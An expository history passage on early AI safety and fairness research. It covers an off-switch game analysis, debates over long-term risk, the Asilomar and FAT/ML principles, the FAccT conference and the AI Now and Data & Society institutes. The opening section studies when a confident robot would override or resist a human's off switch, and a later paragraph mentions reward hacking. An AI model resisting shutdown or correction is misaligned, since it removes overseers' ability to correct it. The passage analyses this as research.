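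Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The human knows which is true and chooses rationally. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: $0.6\times 10+0.4\times(-10)=2$
- Switching itself off: $0$
- Deferring to the human: $0.6\times 10+0.4\times 0=6$

Deferring is best because the human will stop the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. For any action of uncertain value $U$, the gain from deferring to a rational human, compared with the robot's next best option, is

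$$\Delta=\min\big\{E[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; E[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

The first term, the advantage over switching off, is $0.6\times 10=6$. The second, the advantage over acting at once, is $0.4\times 10=4$. The smaller of the two, 4, is the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone.

That incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and disappears when it is certain. Human error can also remove it. If the human makes the wrong choice a fraction $e$ of the time, and the robot assigns probability $p$ to the action being good, deferring is worth $10p-10e$ and acting is worth $20p-10$. When $p$ is at least one half, deferring is therefore better than acting only if $e$ is less than $1-p$, the robot's estimate of the chance that acting would be a mistake.

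| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a rational human | Gain from deferring | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Never pays |

Sometimes a machine should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They assumed milder human error than the table does, with mistakes becoming rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might hold, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

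The practical advice is to build machines that are uncertain about their objectives. But a machine that learns from people will usually become less uncertain, and if it becomes confident of something false, it will have a reason to override the person who could correct it. The game also assumes that the robot already aims at the human's good, which is a large part of what alignment researchers were trying to achieve. It has only one human, and although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that this person could represent the whole human race, people disagree about what they want. A judge, a defendant and a future victim may all want different things from COMPAS, and the game does not specify who should control the switch.

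### Was it all speculation?

Many AI researchers thought the subject was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this objection. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a conference in March 2016, according to Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from the systems engineers were then building to the dangers Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking described. In a 2017 talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), Ng also said that talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs, a complaint similar to Crawford's.

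The main professional societies were sceptical too. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* collects responses to a 2016 government request for information. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. It still said that research on making AI safer was urgent, and it wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

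Some of the disagreement was about a danger that safety researchers hadn't raised. In the Stanford talk, Ng argued that there was no clear path to sentient AI, but none of the four premises requires sentience. In MIRI's submission to the White House, Soares explained that the worry was about machines that pursue their programmed goals too well, rather than machines that become conscious and rebel.

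Proponents answered the charge of speculation by arguing that uncertainty is a reason to prepare. Russell and colleagues compared safety research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The insurance comparison is imperfect because insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year, and nobody had such figures for AI. The Rutherford story is only one example of a failed prediction, and someone could also collect stories of inventions that never arrived. But the reply doesn't need a precise probability, only a chance large enough to justify a modest amount of research. Many specialists thought the chance was much larger than that. In a survey that the White House cited, half of the AI researchers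 thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The Mars comparison also leaves out the third premise. People could watch Mars fill up and change course, but they might not be able to do so with a machine that resists correction.

A harder objection is that, even if the danger is real, nobody can do useful work on it so early. In a LessWrong discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader argued that safety and capability have to develop together, and that even a primitive working prototype is immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had anticipated that their work might prove irrelevant, but argued that the alternative to starting now was trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. They asked readers to imagine the chagrin of needing the theory in a few decades and finding that the field had made no progress.

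That is a good reason for someone to start early, but it doesn't show that MIRI had picked the right problems. If the machines were fifty years away, later researchers would know far more about how they worked. This objection applies less to Amodei and colleagues, because they proposed experiments on existing methods and expected the results to help with both near and distant risks.

### Where fairness, privacy and law fitted in

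Safety researchers defined the scope of their subject in different ways. The last row of this table covers the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference that January.

| Document | Discrimination by AI | Privacy | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Absent | Included | Included, with questions on liability and autonomous weapons |
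| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Listed as other researchers' work | Listed as other researchers' work | Absent, though "policy" is on the same list |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Absent | Included, in two principles | Included, on court decisions and updating legal systems |

The MIRI agenda uses the word "fairness" only as an example of a human motive that a machine need not share. Soares and Fallenstein chose neglected problems and left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because other people were already working on it. They worried that whoever controlled a superintelligence would hold unprecedented power, but largely set aside the moral questions this raised.

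The omission is more surprising in *Research Priorities*, which has a section on law and ethics. Russell and colleagues asked how a right to privacy should limit AI that interprets phone calls and camera footage. They mentioned race, class and gender once, when they warned that automation could widen inequality along those lines. They did not ask whether a program might itself discriminate, although Barocas and Selbst had posted their article on that subject months earlier. The two circles were already in contact. Ryan Calo, who later wrote the *Nature* article with Crawford, gave feedback on the paper.

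Amodei and colleagues were the most explicit about how their work related to other fields. They said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and policy, cited research on discrimination in hiring, and expected useful overlap between these subjects and their own. They also listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute among other communities, and described MIRI's work as more philosophical.

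Some of that overlap was already in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper proposed building a speech recogniser that knows when it is unsure, because existing ones were overconfident in their mistakes on noisy or accented speech. It treated this as a reliability problem, but to a fairness researcher, a product that works worse for people with certain accents also treats them unequally. The paper also said that systems which only make recommendations, such as speech systems, usually have limited potential for harm. Fairness researchers thought that COMPAS, which also only made recommendations, could lead to people losing their freedom.

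### The Asilomar and FAT/ML principles

Rohde (2018) compared the Asilomar list with the five FAT/ML principles in *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes*, written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The Asilomar organisers circulated a draft, revised it with the participants, and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported. The FAT/ML document came from a 2016 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, where 13 of the 39 participants signed it.

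| Subject | Asilomar principles | FAT/ML principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Designers and builders share moral responsibility for how people use advanced AI | A named person must deal with harm promptly |
| Explanation | Of any harm, and of AI's part in court decisions | Of decisions in general, in plain language |
| Outside checks | By a competent authority, for court decisions | By any interested third party |
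| Discrimination between groups | Absent | Included |
| Redress for people harmed | Absent | Included |
| Privacy | Included | Left out because others had covered it |
| Human rights and shared prosperity | Included | Absent |
| Arms races, self-improving AI and superintelligence | Included | Absent |
| Intended readers | Seldom specified | Developers and product managers |

Both lists make people responsible for what AI does and call for explanations, but they would set different requirements for COMPAS. Under the Asilomar principles, a court would need an explanation that a competent authority could check. Under *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, the developer would also have to compare error rates across groups and give defendants a way to complain. In an article reposted by The Living Library, some of the FAT/ML signatories explained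 that by "responsibility" they meant redress and the authority to make changes inside a company, not legal liability.

Rohde found the Asilomar list broader but vague. The list calls, for example, for a "constructive and healthy" exchange between researchers and policymakers, which readers could interpret very differently. A 90% approval rule probably encourages such wording, since few people will vote against it. Hibbard (2017), who was himself part of the debate about advanced AI, argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the two principles on transparency were much too narrow, because many of a powerful system's actions would be too complex and subtle for people to notice.

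Rohde thought the FAT/ML principles far more practical, but ethically too narrow. A system that treats everyone equally badly could pass a test that only compares groups, and the document doesn't mention human rights. It also leaves out the clients and officials who commission these systems. Neither list was enforceable or specified when a system should be banned.

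## The fairness workshop that became a conference

The FAT/ML group behind those principles began with a one-day workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised it at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Just over five years later it had grown into a four-day conference with more than 600 attendees. Safety researchers hardly took part, but lawyers and social scientists joined the computer scientists, and many of them doubted that a mathematical definition could capture fairness.

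### One day in Montreal

Cathy O'Neil described the workshop on her blog, mathbabe, though she missed the first two talks. She arrived during Hanna Wallach's talk, which became Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*. Wallach proposed that machine learning specialists work alongside social scientists. O'Neil liked the idea but pointed out that finance had no tradition of employing social scientists this way, so one might not be there when a bank was about to deploy an important model.

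Michael Tschantz then presented experiments that he and Anupam Datta had run on Google's advertising. They set up fake users who differed only in gender and recorded the ads each one saw. The fake men saw far more ads about jobs paying over $200,000. This looked like discrimination, but it was hard to tell who was responsible. The ads were really for career coaching, and the advertisers may have decided that men were more willing to pay for it. Google also kept changing its software and advertisers kept changing their budgets, so the same experiment might give a different result an hour later. O'Neil still wanted to know who saw most of the ads from Google's 100 largest advertisers.

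Other speakers proposed ways to make decisions fairer or easier to check. Sorelle Friedler, who worked with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, suggested ranking people only against others in their own group. In O'Neil's example, a mathematics department that wants 40% of its graduate students to be women would rank women and men separately, then admit people from the top of each list. O'Neil recognised this as affirmative action and approved of it. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would prove an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everybody. Such records could expose a court that punished some drug users under different rules from others, but they couldn't show that the rules were fair.

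David Robinson and Harlan Yu had worked with civil rights groups in Washington and contributed to the White House's big data report. Their talk led the participants to discuss how to persuade politicians. Congressional hearings were full of cherry-picked examples, and the participants decided they needed some of their own, preferably about innocent people whom an algorithm had wronged. ProPublica's reporting on COMPAS gave them a famous one in 2016.

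On the closing panel, participants debated whether credit-scoring models should be open source, who would benefit if they were, and what would happen once people could adjust their behaviour to the formula.

### From workshop to conference

A second workshop followed in 2015. FAT/ML's call for papers, *3rd Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, lists the third in New York on 18 November 2016, alongside the Data Transparency Lab's conference. SoGood's *Related events* lists a fourth in 2017. The new conference had already met once when FAT/ML held its fifth workshop, over two days in Stockholm in July 2018. Researchers in neighbouring subjects had started similar workshops, including FAT/REC on recommender systems, Ethics in NLP on language processing, and DAT on data and algorithmic transparency. The asterisk in FAT* was a wildcard, a symbol that can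 stand for anything, and covered all of them.

FAT*, now called ACM FAccT, held its first conference on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. The organizers expected over 450 people and offered latecomers a waiting list on the conference website. A committee of 46 researchers chose 17 papers and 6 tutorials. Latanya Sweeney, who had studied racial bias in online ads, gave one keynote. Deborah Hellman, a law professor who asked what makes discrimination wrong, gave the other.

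The committee gave one prize for technical work and another for technical work that was also interdisciplinary. Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson won the first for measuring how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become fairer. Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues won the second for a study of software that helped staff screen calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Friedler, who co-chaired the committee, hoped for more papers like the hotline study because it examined the social setting as well as the statistics.

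The money came from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook's research arm and the software company H2O.ai. The first paper on the programme was about discrimination in targeted advertising, so Google and Facebook were helping to pay for research on their own business.

The conference affiliated in 2019 with the Association for Computing Machinery, which had endorsed accountability principles in 2017. More than 500 people attended the second meeting in Atlanta on 29–31 January, according to Georgia Tech's *Fairness in Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* (2019). Jamie Morgenstern, who chaired it with Data & Society founder danah boyd, told the university that if computer scientists discussed these issues only among themselves, "we will invariably get it wrong."

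ACM FAccT's programme for Atlanta lists 41 papers, more than twice as many as the year before. Authors had submitted them to eight tracks, such as theory and privacy, systems, and measurement and audits. Ryan Calo, who had written the *Nature* article with Kate Crawford, co-chaired the track for law, policy and the humanities. Some of the tutorial time went to people whom the software had assessed. In one tutorial, Glenn Rodriguez and Cynthia Conti-Cook described Rodriguez's fight against the COMPAS score that had figured in his parole denial.

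Company researchers also helped run the meeting. Of the 23 track chairs on ACM FAccT's committee list for 2019, three worked at Google and one at Microsoft. Microsoft Research employed both tutorial chairs, one of the two programme chairs, and boyd.

### The argument over formal fairness

Some participants were already uneasy in 2018. In _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, Benthall described a "mathematization of ethics", citing Menon and Williamson's prize paper as the main example. Computer scientists had defined fairness in at least 21 ways and proved that some of the definitions conflict. In Benthall's view, they had only rediscovered that fairness is a political question. Large technology companies answer to shareholders, customers and regulators, so they would have reasons to be unfair even if someone solved the mathematics. Benthall accused the conference of offering "technical band-aids"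 for social and economic problems, and proposed adding a J to its name, for justice.

The clearest case was *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software. The software was less accurate for women and for people with darker skin, and least accurate for darker-skinned women. The two speakers were proud that some of the companies had since improved their products. Part of the audience saw this as a victory, but others found it hard to celebrate because it made surveillance more accurate. They disagreed about whether anyone should use the technology and on whom, which error rates could not settle.

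Benthall also complained that few papers criticised the big companies directly, and that many instead examined software used by local governments. This was a little unfair, because the programme included *Gender Shades* and two papers on online advertising. But researchers could more easily study local government software in its setting, as the child-protection paper had done.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) gave the criticism its best-known form in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, presented at the Atlanta meeting. The five included a lawyer, a sociologist and two computer scientists, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, who had presented their own formal method in Montreal. They began with abstraction, the habit programmers depend on of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. But courts and employers are fair or unfair as whole institutions,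 and Selbst and colleagues thought it was a mistake to look for fairness in the software alone. They named five "traps" that follow from this mistake. The table applies each one to software that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date.

| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving people and institutions out of the system | Promising equal treatment without asking how judges use the score |
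| Portability | Moving software to a new setting as if nothing had changed | Selling one county's software to another with different courts |
| Formalism | Treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness | Declaring the score fair because its error rates are equal |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how the software changes the institution | Overlooking judges who stop forming their own view of a case |
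| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be software | Predicting missed hearings when reminders might prevent them |

To illustrate the framing trap, suppose software flags 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, so it passes a test of equal treatment. A judge then detains everyone flagged in the first group but only half of those flagged in the second. The court has detained 30 of every 100 defendants in one group and 15 in the other, but the test doesn't detect this difference. Selbst and colleagues cited research showing that judges do not follow risk scores consistently, so a developer can't promise a fair result without studying the judges too.

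Their argument about formalism relies on law. Firing a woman because she is a woman is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. She loses her job either way, so a formula that looks only at outcomes can't tell the two apart. The US employment regulator's "80% rule" can't settle whether an employer broke the law either. It compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. If the employer hires 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 60%, which counts as a warning sign. Some computer scientists had turned this rule into a mathematical definition of disparate impact, but in court the ratio is only the first step, before arguments about business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives.

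Selbst and colleagues added that fairness depends on context and that people are entitled to keep arguing about it. A developer who writes a single definition into code takes a side in that argument, usually without any public process.

They did not want to abandon the mathematics, and called most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms. They asked designers to focus on the process of building a system and to treat the people around it as part of it. This advice is sensible but expensive, because a county that can't safely borrow its neighbour's software has to pay for its own and for a study of its own judges. A model of how judges behave is another abstraction and will also leave something out. The criticism is strongest against unqualified claims that software is "fair". It is much weaker against narrower claims, such as that a score has unequal error rates, which anyone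 challenging the score in court would want to know.

### What the organisers changed for 2020

The organisers accepted much of this. For the third meeting, in Barcelona on 27–30 January 2020, they replaced the eight tracks with five: computer science, law, social sciences and humanities, practice, and education. Each had its own call for papers, according to ACM FAT*, and together they attracted almost 300 submissions. The organisers had also announced in Atlanta that the conference would be renamed, and it became ACM FAccT straight after the Barcelona meeting.

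They also created CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency), a programme of workshops, panels and other sessions for activists, artists, journalists and academics from any discipline. In its call, ACM FAccT acknowledged that the field's success had attracted "much critique". One session was about when people should refuse to build or use a system at all, the question that the organisers of the 2014 workshop had left out.

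Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Seda Gürses, who ran the programme, published an assessment of it on the CRAFT website. They received 52 proposals and accepted 13, then invited three more sessions. Many sessions were oversubscribed. But only two proposals came from computer scientists, although 12 of the 43 reviewers had a background in computer science or engineering. People from industry helped to coordinate 18 of the proposals, and people from advocacy groups only six. Very few groups that work directly with marginalised communities took part, and Gangadharan and Gürses partly blamed the funding. The money for travel grants came mostly from corporate sponsors, and each person who needed a grant had to make a case to a committee. Meanwhile, company researchers led some of the sessions on where to draw red lines for AI.

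Some of the more mathematical researchers were leaving to start their own symposium. Gangadharan and Gürses feared that the community would fragment, and asked whether CRAFT should continue as a separate programme or become part of the main conference.

*Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020) was more cheerful. Hongsup Shin had attended all three meetings and welcomed the changes, but found that the old divisions persisted in the main hall. Speakers had eight minutes each, and some filled them with equations that much of the audience couldn't follow. Shin wanted the organisers to invite more people from industry, especially from the companies that researchers criticised most.

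### The first four years of papers

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviews the 224 papers the conference published from 2018 to 2021. Two of the researchers read every paper and labelled it by topic, method and data. The team also used software to find clusters of words and citations, and emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom only 60 replied.

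Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%; a paper could have several topics. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between social groups, and few dealt with fair procedure, which Selbst and colleagues had considered central to the law. Work on accountability mostly proposed audits and industry standards that companies could apply to themselves, and contained little about regulation or how to enforce it. Papers on law, ethics and social science became more common over the four years.

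The papers also drew on a narrow range of data. Of the 75 that used a ready-made dataset, 17% used the COMPAS records and 19% used Adult Income, an old collection of American census data. Only 23 of all 224 papers collected original data. This somewhat supports the complaint about abstraction, since researchers who reuse a public file can test a formula without visiting a court.

The questionnaire also asked about values, and respondents wanted the conference to pay more attention to dignity, solidarity, privacy, sustainability and many others, including values from outside the West. Two thirds of those who described their politics chose liberal, and none chose conservative or libertarian. Respondents gave the conference nearly four out of five for exposing them to other disciplines, but they also described a split between technical researchers, social scientists and activists. One had heard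 people speak of engineers "with true disdain", while others thought the technical papers offered small improvements to systems that perhaps nobody should use.

Several people worried that companies could adopt the easiest parts of the research to make harmful products look legitimate, and that some questions were hard to ask from inside a company. They suggested stricter disclosure of funding and fewer corporate researchers among the organisers. One hoped instead that companies could find a way to contribute meaningfully.

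The survey had a response rate of 6.5%, so its answers are a better guide to what people in the field were arguing about than to how many held each view. Laufer and colleagues did not measure how much companies paid or how many authors companies employed, so the survey can't show whether industry money changed the research. The figures on topics are more reliable because they cover every paper.

### Safety in the 2018 and 2019 programmes

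None of the 58 papers from the conference's first two years has a title about AI accidents, loss of control or advanced AI. ACM FAccT's 2018 programme lists the speakers' employers, and nobody on it came from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI or DeepMind. None of the 2019 organisers or reviewers came from those four organisations either.

The talk whose title sounded most like AI safety was Sweeney's 2018 keynote, "Saving Humanity", and its abstract included the question "Is humanity itself at risk". Sweeney was concerned about unelected technology designers whose decisions increasingly worked like laws. The danger she described was a loss of democratic control to people in companies, and it did not involve superintelligence.

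The two communities worked on some of the same technical problems but described them in different terms. One 2019 paper, *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, proposed a way for a model to flag inputs unlike anything in its training data. For example, a model trained on handwritten digits will classify a picture of a shoe as a digit, and the method can show that the answer should not be trusted. Amodei and colleagues called this problem distributional shift.

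At least one researcher worked in both communities. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, had two papers in Atlanta with Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, the workshop's co-founder. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, they and John Miller studied what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better score. This resembles reward hacking, except that people, rather than a machine, exploit the formula. A lender that expects applicants to do this can raise its standards to protect itself, but then deserving applicants have to spend more effort to qualify, and the burden can fall hardest on the already disadvantaged.

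The programmes list only accepted work, so they don't show whether safety researchers had papers rejected or never submitted any. The 2019 call from ACM FAccT gave them little reason to submit. None of its more than twenty topics under fairness, accountability and transparency concerned accidents or the control of autonomous systems, though the organisers said the list was not complete. Even Laufer and colleagues' "long-term impact" category covered feedback loops, polarisation and disinformation, but not loss of control. "Safety" appears in their results only as one of the values that people wanted the conference to add.

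## Independent research centres on the social effects of AI

Two institutes in New York employed some of the fairness researchers who met at the annual FAT* conference: Data & Society, which danah boyd founded in 2013, and AI Now, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker opened in 2017. Both hired social scientists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, and studied what happened when employers, hospitals and governments used AI. But all three founders also held jobs at Microsoft or Google, and critics doubted that institutes with such ties could hold the industry to account.

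### Data & Society

boyd had worked at Microsoft Research since 2009, and a gift from Microsoft started the institute, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance*. Foundations soon joined in. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* lists Gates, Omidyar and Ford among the early backers, along with two grants from the MacArthur Foundation. The larger grant, $875,000, paid for research on technology in education. The other, $400,000 over two years, went to a project called Intelligence and Autonomy, about software that makes decisions in place of people. Its researchers planned case studies and policy forums, because they thought nobody had a coherent policy for protecting the public from such software.

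On 17 March 2014, boyd held a conference on the social and ethical side of big data, while Podesta's group was still working on its report on the subject. Helen Nissenbaum, Geoffrey Bowker and Kate Crawford helped organise it. The Sloan Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* records a grant for the event, and Data & Society (2014) also thanked Ford, MacArthur, Knight, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and Microsoft Research.

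The conference fed into the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, which boyd's institute ran with money from the National Science Foundation. The database Grantome lists the grant as $299,840, for April 2014 to September 2016. The council's *Members* page includes Crawford, Bowker and Solon Barocas. The council dealt with a gap in research ethics. Traditional rules suit a scientist who recruits volunteers and asks for their consent, but a data scientist can study millions of people through records that companies already hold. In *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*, Metcalf, Keller and boyd (2016) drew on two years of the council's meetings and asked whether to exempt big data research from the old norms, force it to follow them, or write new ones.

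Data & Society's researchers also did fieldwork. In 2017 they won a grant for ethnographic studies of AI systems that rely on human labour the public doesn't see, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. Ethnographic studies involve spending time with people and watching what they do. A filter for offensive posts, for instance, may look automatic, although people label its training examples and check the difficult cases. Comparing the filter's error rates would reveal nothing about those workers. Others at the institute wrote about theory. Andrew Selbst and boyd, who both worked there, wrote the paper on the "traps" of formal fairness with three other people.

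Microsoft made its last grant to the institute in 2017. It continued without the company's funding and had about forty staff by 2022, according to Data & Society (2022).

### The launch of AI Now

Crawford and Whittaker chaired a symposium called AI Now with the White House in July 2016. They held a second one at the MIT Media Lab on 10 July 2017 and announced that they were turning AI Now into an institute. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) gives the attendance as 299, with another 390 people on the waiting list and 2,310 watching online. Google offices in the United States and Britain hosted three viewing parties.

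The opening talk, which the AI Now Institute published as *AI Now 2017 Symposium* (2017), took its examples from the previous twelve months. Two researchers had claimed they could identify convicted criminals from photographs of their faces with 90% accuracy. Uber had used behavioural economics to nudge its drivers into working longer hours. In a more hopeful example, a judge in Texas had ruled that teachers had a right to challenge the scores an algorithm gave them. Crawford and Whittaker complained that the White House office they had worked with in 2016 had since gone quiet on AI. Their institute would study bias and inclusion, labour and automation, rights and liberties, and "critical infrastructure and safety". Its first partner was the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

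AI Now opened at New York University on 15 November 2017, with support from six of the university's schools, including engineering, law and business. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* names four members of its advisory board:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the California Supreme Court
- Sherrilyn Ifill, head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation
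- Nicole Wong, a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama administration
- Cynthia Dwork, the Harvard computer scientist who co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*

None of the four worked on alignment. Gershgorn (2017) wrote in the Quartz article *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger* that there was almost no research on how AI affects society. This was an exaggeration, as Data & Society was already four years old and the FAT/ML workshops were about to become a conference. NYU Tandon described AI Now as the first institute of its kind, but Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had opened a year earlier.

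### What AI Now meant by safety

AI Now called its fourth research area "Safety and Critical Infrastructure", but an AI safety researcher would probably have expected different work under that name. For its first grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, AI Now promised to examine how organisations were building AI into existing critical infrastructure, with attention to bias, data collection and healthcare. The danger was that a hospital or a public service would come to rely on software that nobody had properly tested.

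*AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) described a pattern of companies experimenting on the public without notifying people, getting their consent or facing consequences when something went wrong. Its examples included deaths caused by self-driving cars in March 2018 and leaked documents showing that IBM's Watson software had produced "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations for treating cancer.

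Amodei and colleagues could also have called some of these failures accidents, but they would have looked for the cause in the objective or the training and tried to fix it with better learning methods. AI Now's researchers looked at the hospital and the company, asking who had approved the system, who bore the risk and who would be held responsible for the harm. They didn't discuss machines that might resist correction.

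The two approaches also lead to different regulators. In the 2017 talk, Crawford and Whittaker had welcomed growing calls for accountability, including the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's proposal for a National Algorithm Safety Board. By 2018 Whittaker and colleagues doubted that a national AI safety body could know enough about every field. They preferred to strengthen existing agencies, using those that oversee American aviation and road safety as models. This approach suits software with one job, such as steering a car, better than it suits a general-purpose system. No single agency would be responsible for a general-purpose system, and none might examine it before somebody used it in that agency's field.

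Crawford explained part of the difference in a 2021 interview with MIT Technology Review, *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power*. She rejected the assumption that computers are like human brains and will "slowly grow into these supernatural beings". She said that what people called intelligence was "statistical analysis at scale", with all the problems of the data. That description fits COMPAS much better than it fits the systems companies have built since.

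Safety was also the least settled of the four areas. The 2017 annual report covered the other three but replaced safety with a chapter on ethics and governance, and the institute listed safety again in 2018. In 2024, the AI Now Institute published a study of how to assure the safety of military AI, which is again about equipment that armed forces use or plan to use.

### From testing for bias to challenging companies

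The new institute's first report, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), made ten recommendations, half of them about testing, monitoring or documenting AI systems. It recommended that courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices stop using "black box" systems that outsiders couldn't audit. It also recommended that companies check for bias before releasing a product, keep checking afterwards, and record where their training data came from.

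Barocas and Selbst edited the AI Now 2017 Report, which repeats their earlier warning that no technical fix can permanently remove bias. Campolo and colleagues also noted in the report that employers were using AI to monitor and manage workers, which shifted power towards employers, but on that subject they mainly called for more research.

A year later, after scandals at Facebook, Google and Amazon, Whittaker and colleagues made accountability their main theme. One of their cases was that of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. A nurse had assessed her as needing 56 hours of home care a week, but the state then switched to a secret formula that cut her hours without explanation. In another case, the US immigration agency had altered its risk software to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody. The software's false positive rate was therefore 100% for every group,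 so comparing those rates across groups would have revealed no problem.

Developers could have followed much of the 2017 advice by themselves, but the 2018 advice required help from legislators, courts and unions. Whittaker and colleagues wanted companies to give up trade secrecy when they sold software to governments, and to put ordinary employees on their boards. They wanted funding for lawsuits and community groups, and protection for workers who protested. They asked companies to account for the whole supply chain behind an AI system, including its energy use and the poorly paid people who label its data.

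Their advice on recognition software shows the change most clearly. Facial recognition identifies people, while affect recognition is supposed to read their emotions or personality from their faces, though it has little scientific support. They made no recommendation about either in 2017. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues asked for strict regulation and a right for communities to refuse both. Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019), in *AI Now 2019 Report*, went further and asked regulators to ban affect recognition from important decisions, such as hiring. They also wanted governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive settings, as The Next Web reported. By then they had little faith in persuading companies. According to Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report*, they attributed most of the pressure for limits on AI to community groups, workers, journalists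 and researchers, and little to corporate ethics statements.

The institute has kept to this course. AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025) describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power".

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

AI Now, Data & Society and FAT/ML all received money from one new fund. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each promised it $10 million. The Knight Foundation promised $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The donors wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and religious leaders to help shape AI, instead of leaving it to engineers. The fund's first subjects were media, criminal justice and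 self-driving cars.

The fund gave out $23.3 million between 2017 and 2022. Etulain and colleagues, whom its administrators hired to evaluate it, break the total down by how the recipients were chosen:

| Route | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center | 5 | $14.5 million | 62% |
| Grants through the contacts of the director and the two universities | 29 | $8.1 million | 35% |
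| Open competition, on AI and the news | 7 | $0.75 million | 3% |

The two universities therefore received most of the money from a fund that they helped to run. The organisers wanted to decide quickly, without a very formal process, which favoured people they already knew. Only six of the 39 recipients were outside the United States.

About a quarter of the recipients linked their work to a specific change in policy or company practice. AI Now, for example, reported that the Canadian government had proposed impact assessments for all its automated decision systems, an idea the institute had promoted. These reports are weak evidence of influence, because Etulain and colleagues relied heavily on the recipients' own accounts and companies seldom explained why they made changes. The money's effect on the field is clearer, since organisers of the FAT/ML conference credited it with letting them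 move from a small workshop to a standalone meeting.

### How independent were the centres?

People noticed early that money from the technology industry was funding its critics. In January 2017, the article *As Concern Grows, Another Philanthropy-Backed AI Watchdog Launches* noted that some of the big donors came from technology and suggested that such people would best understand its dangers.

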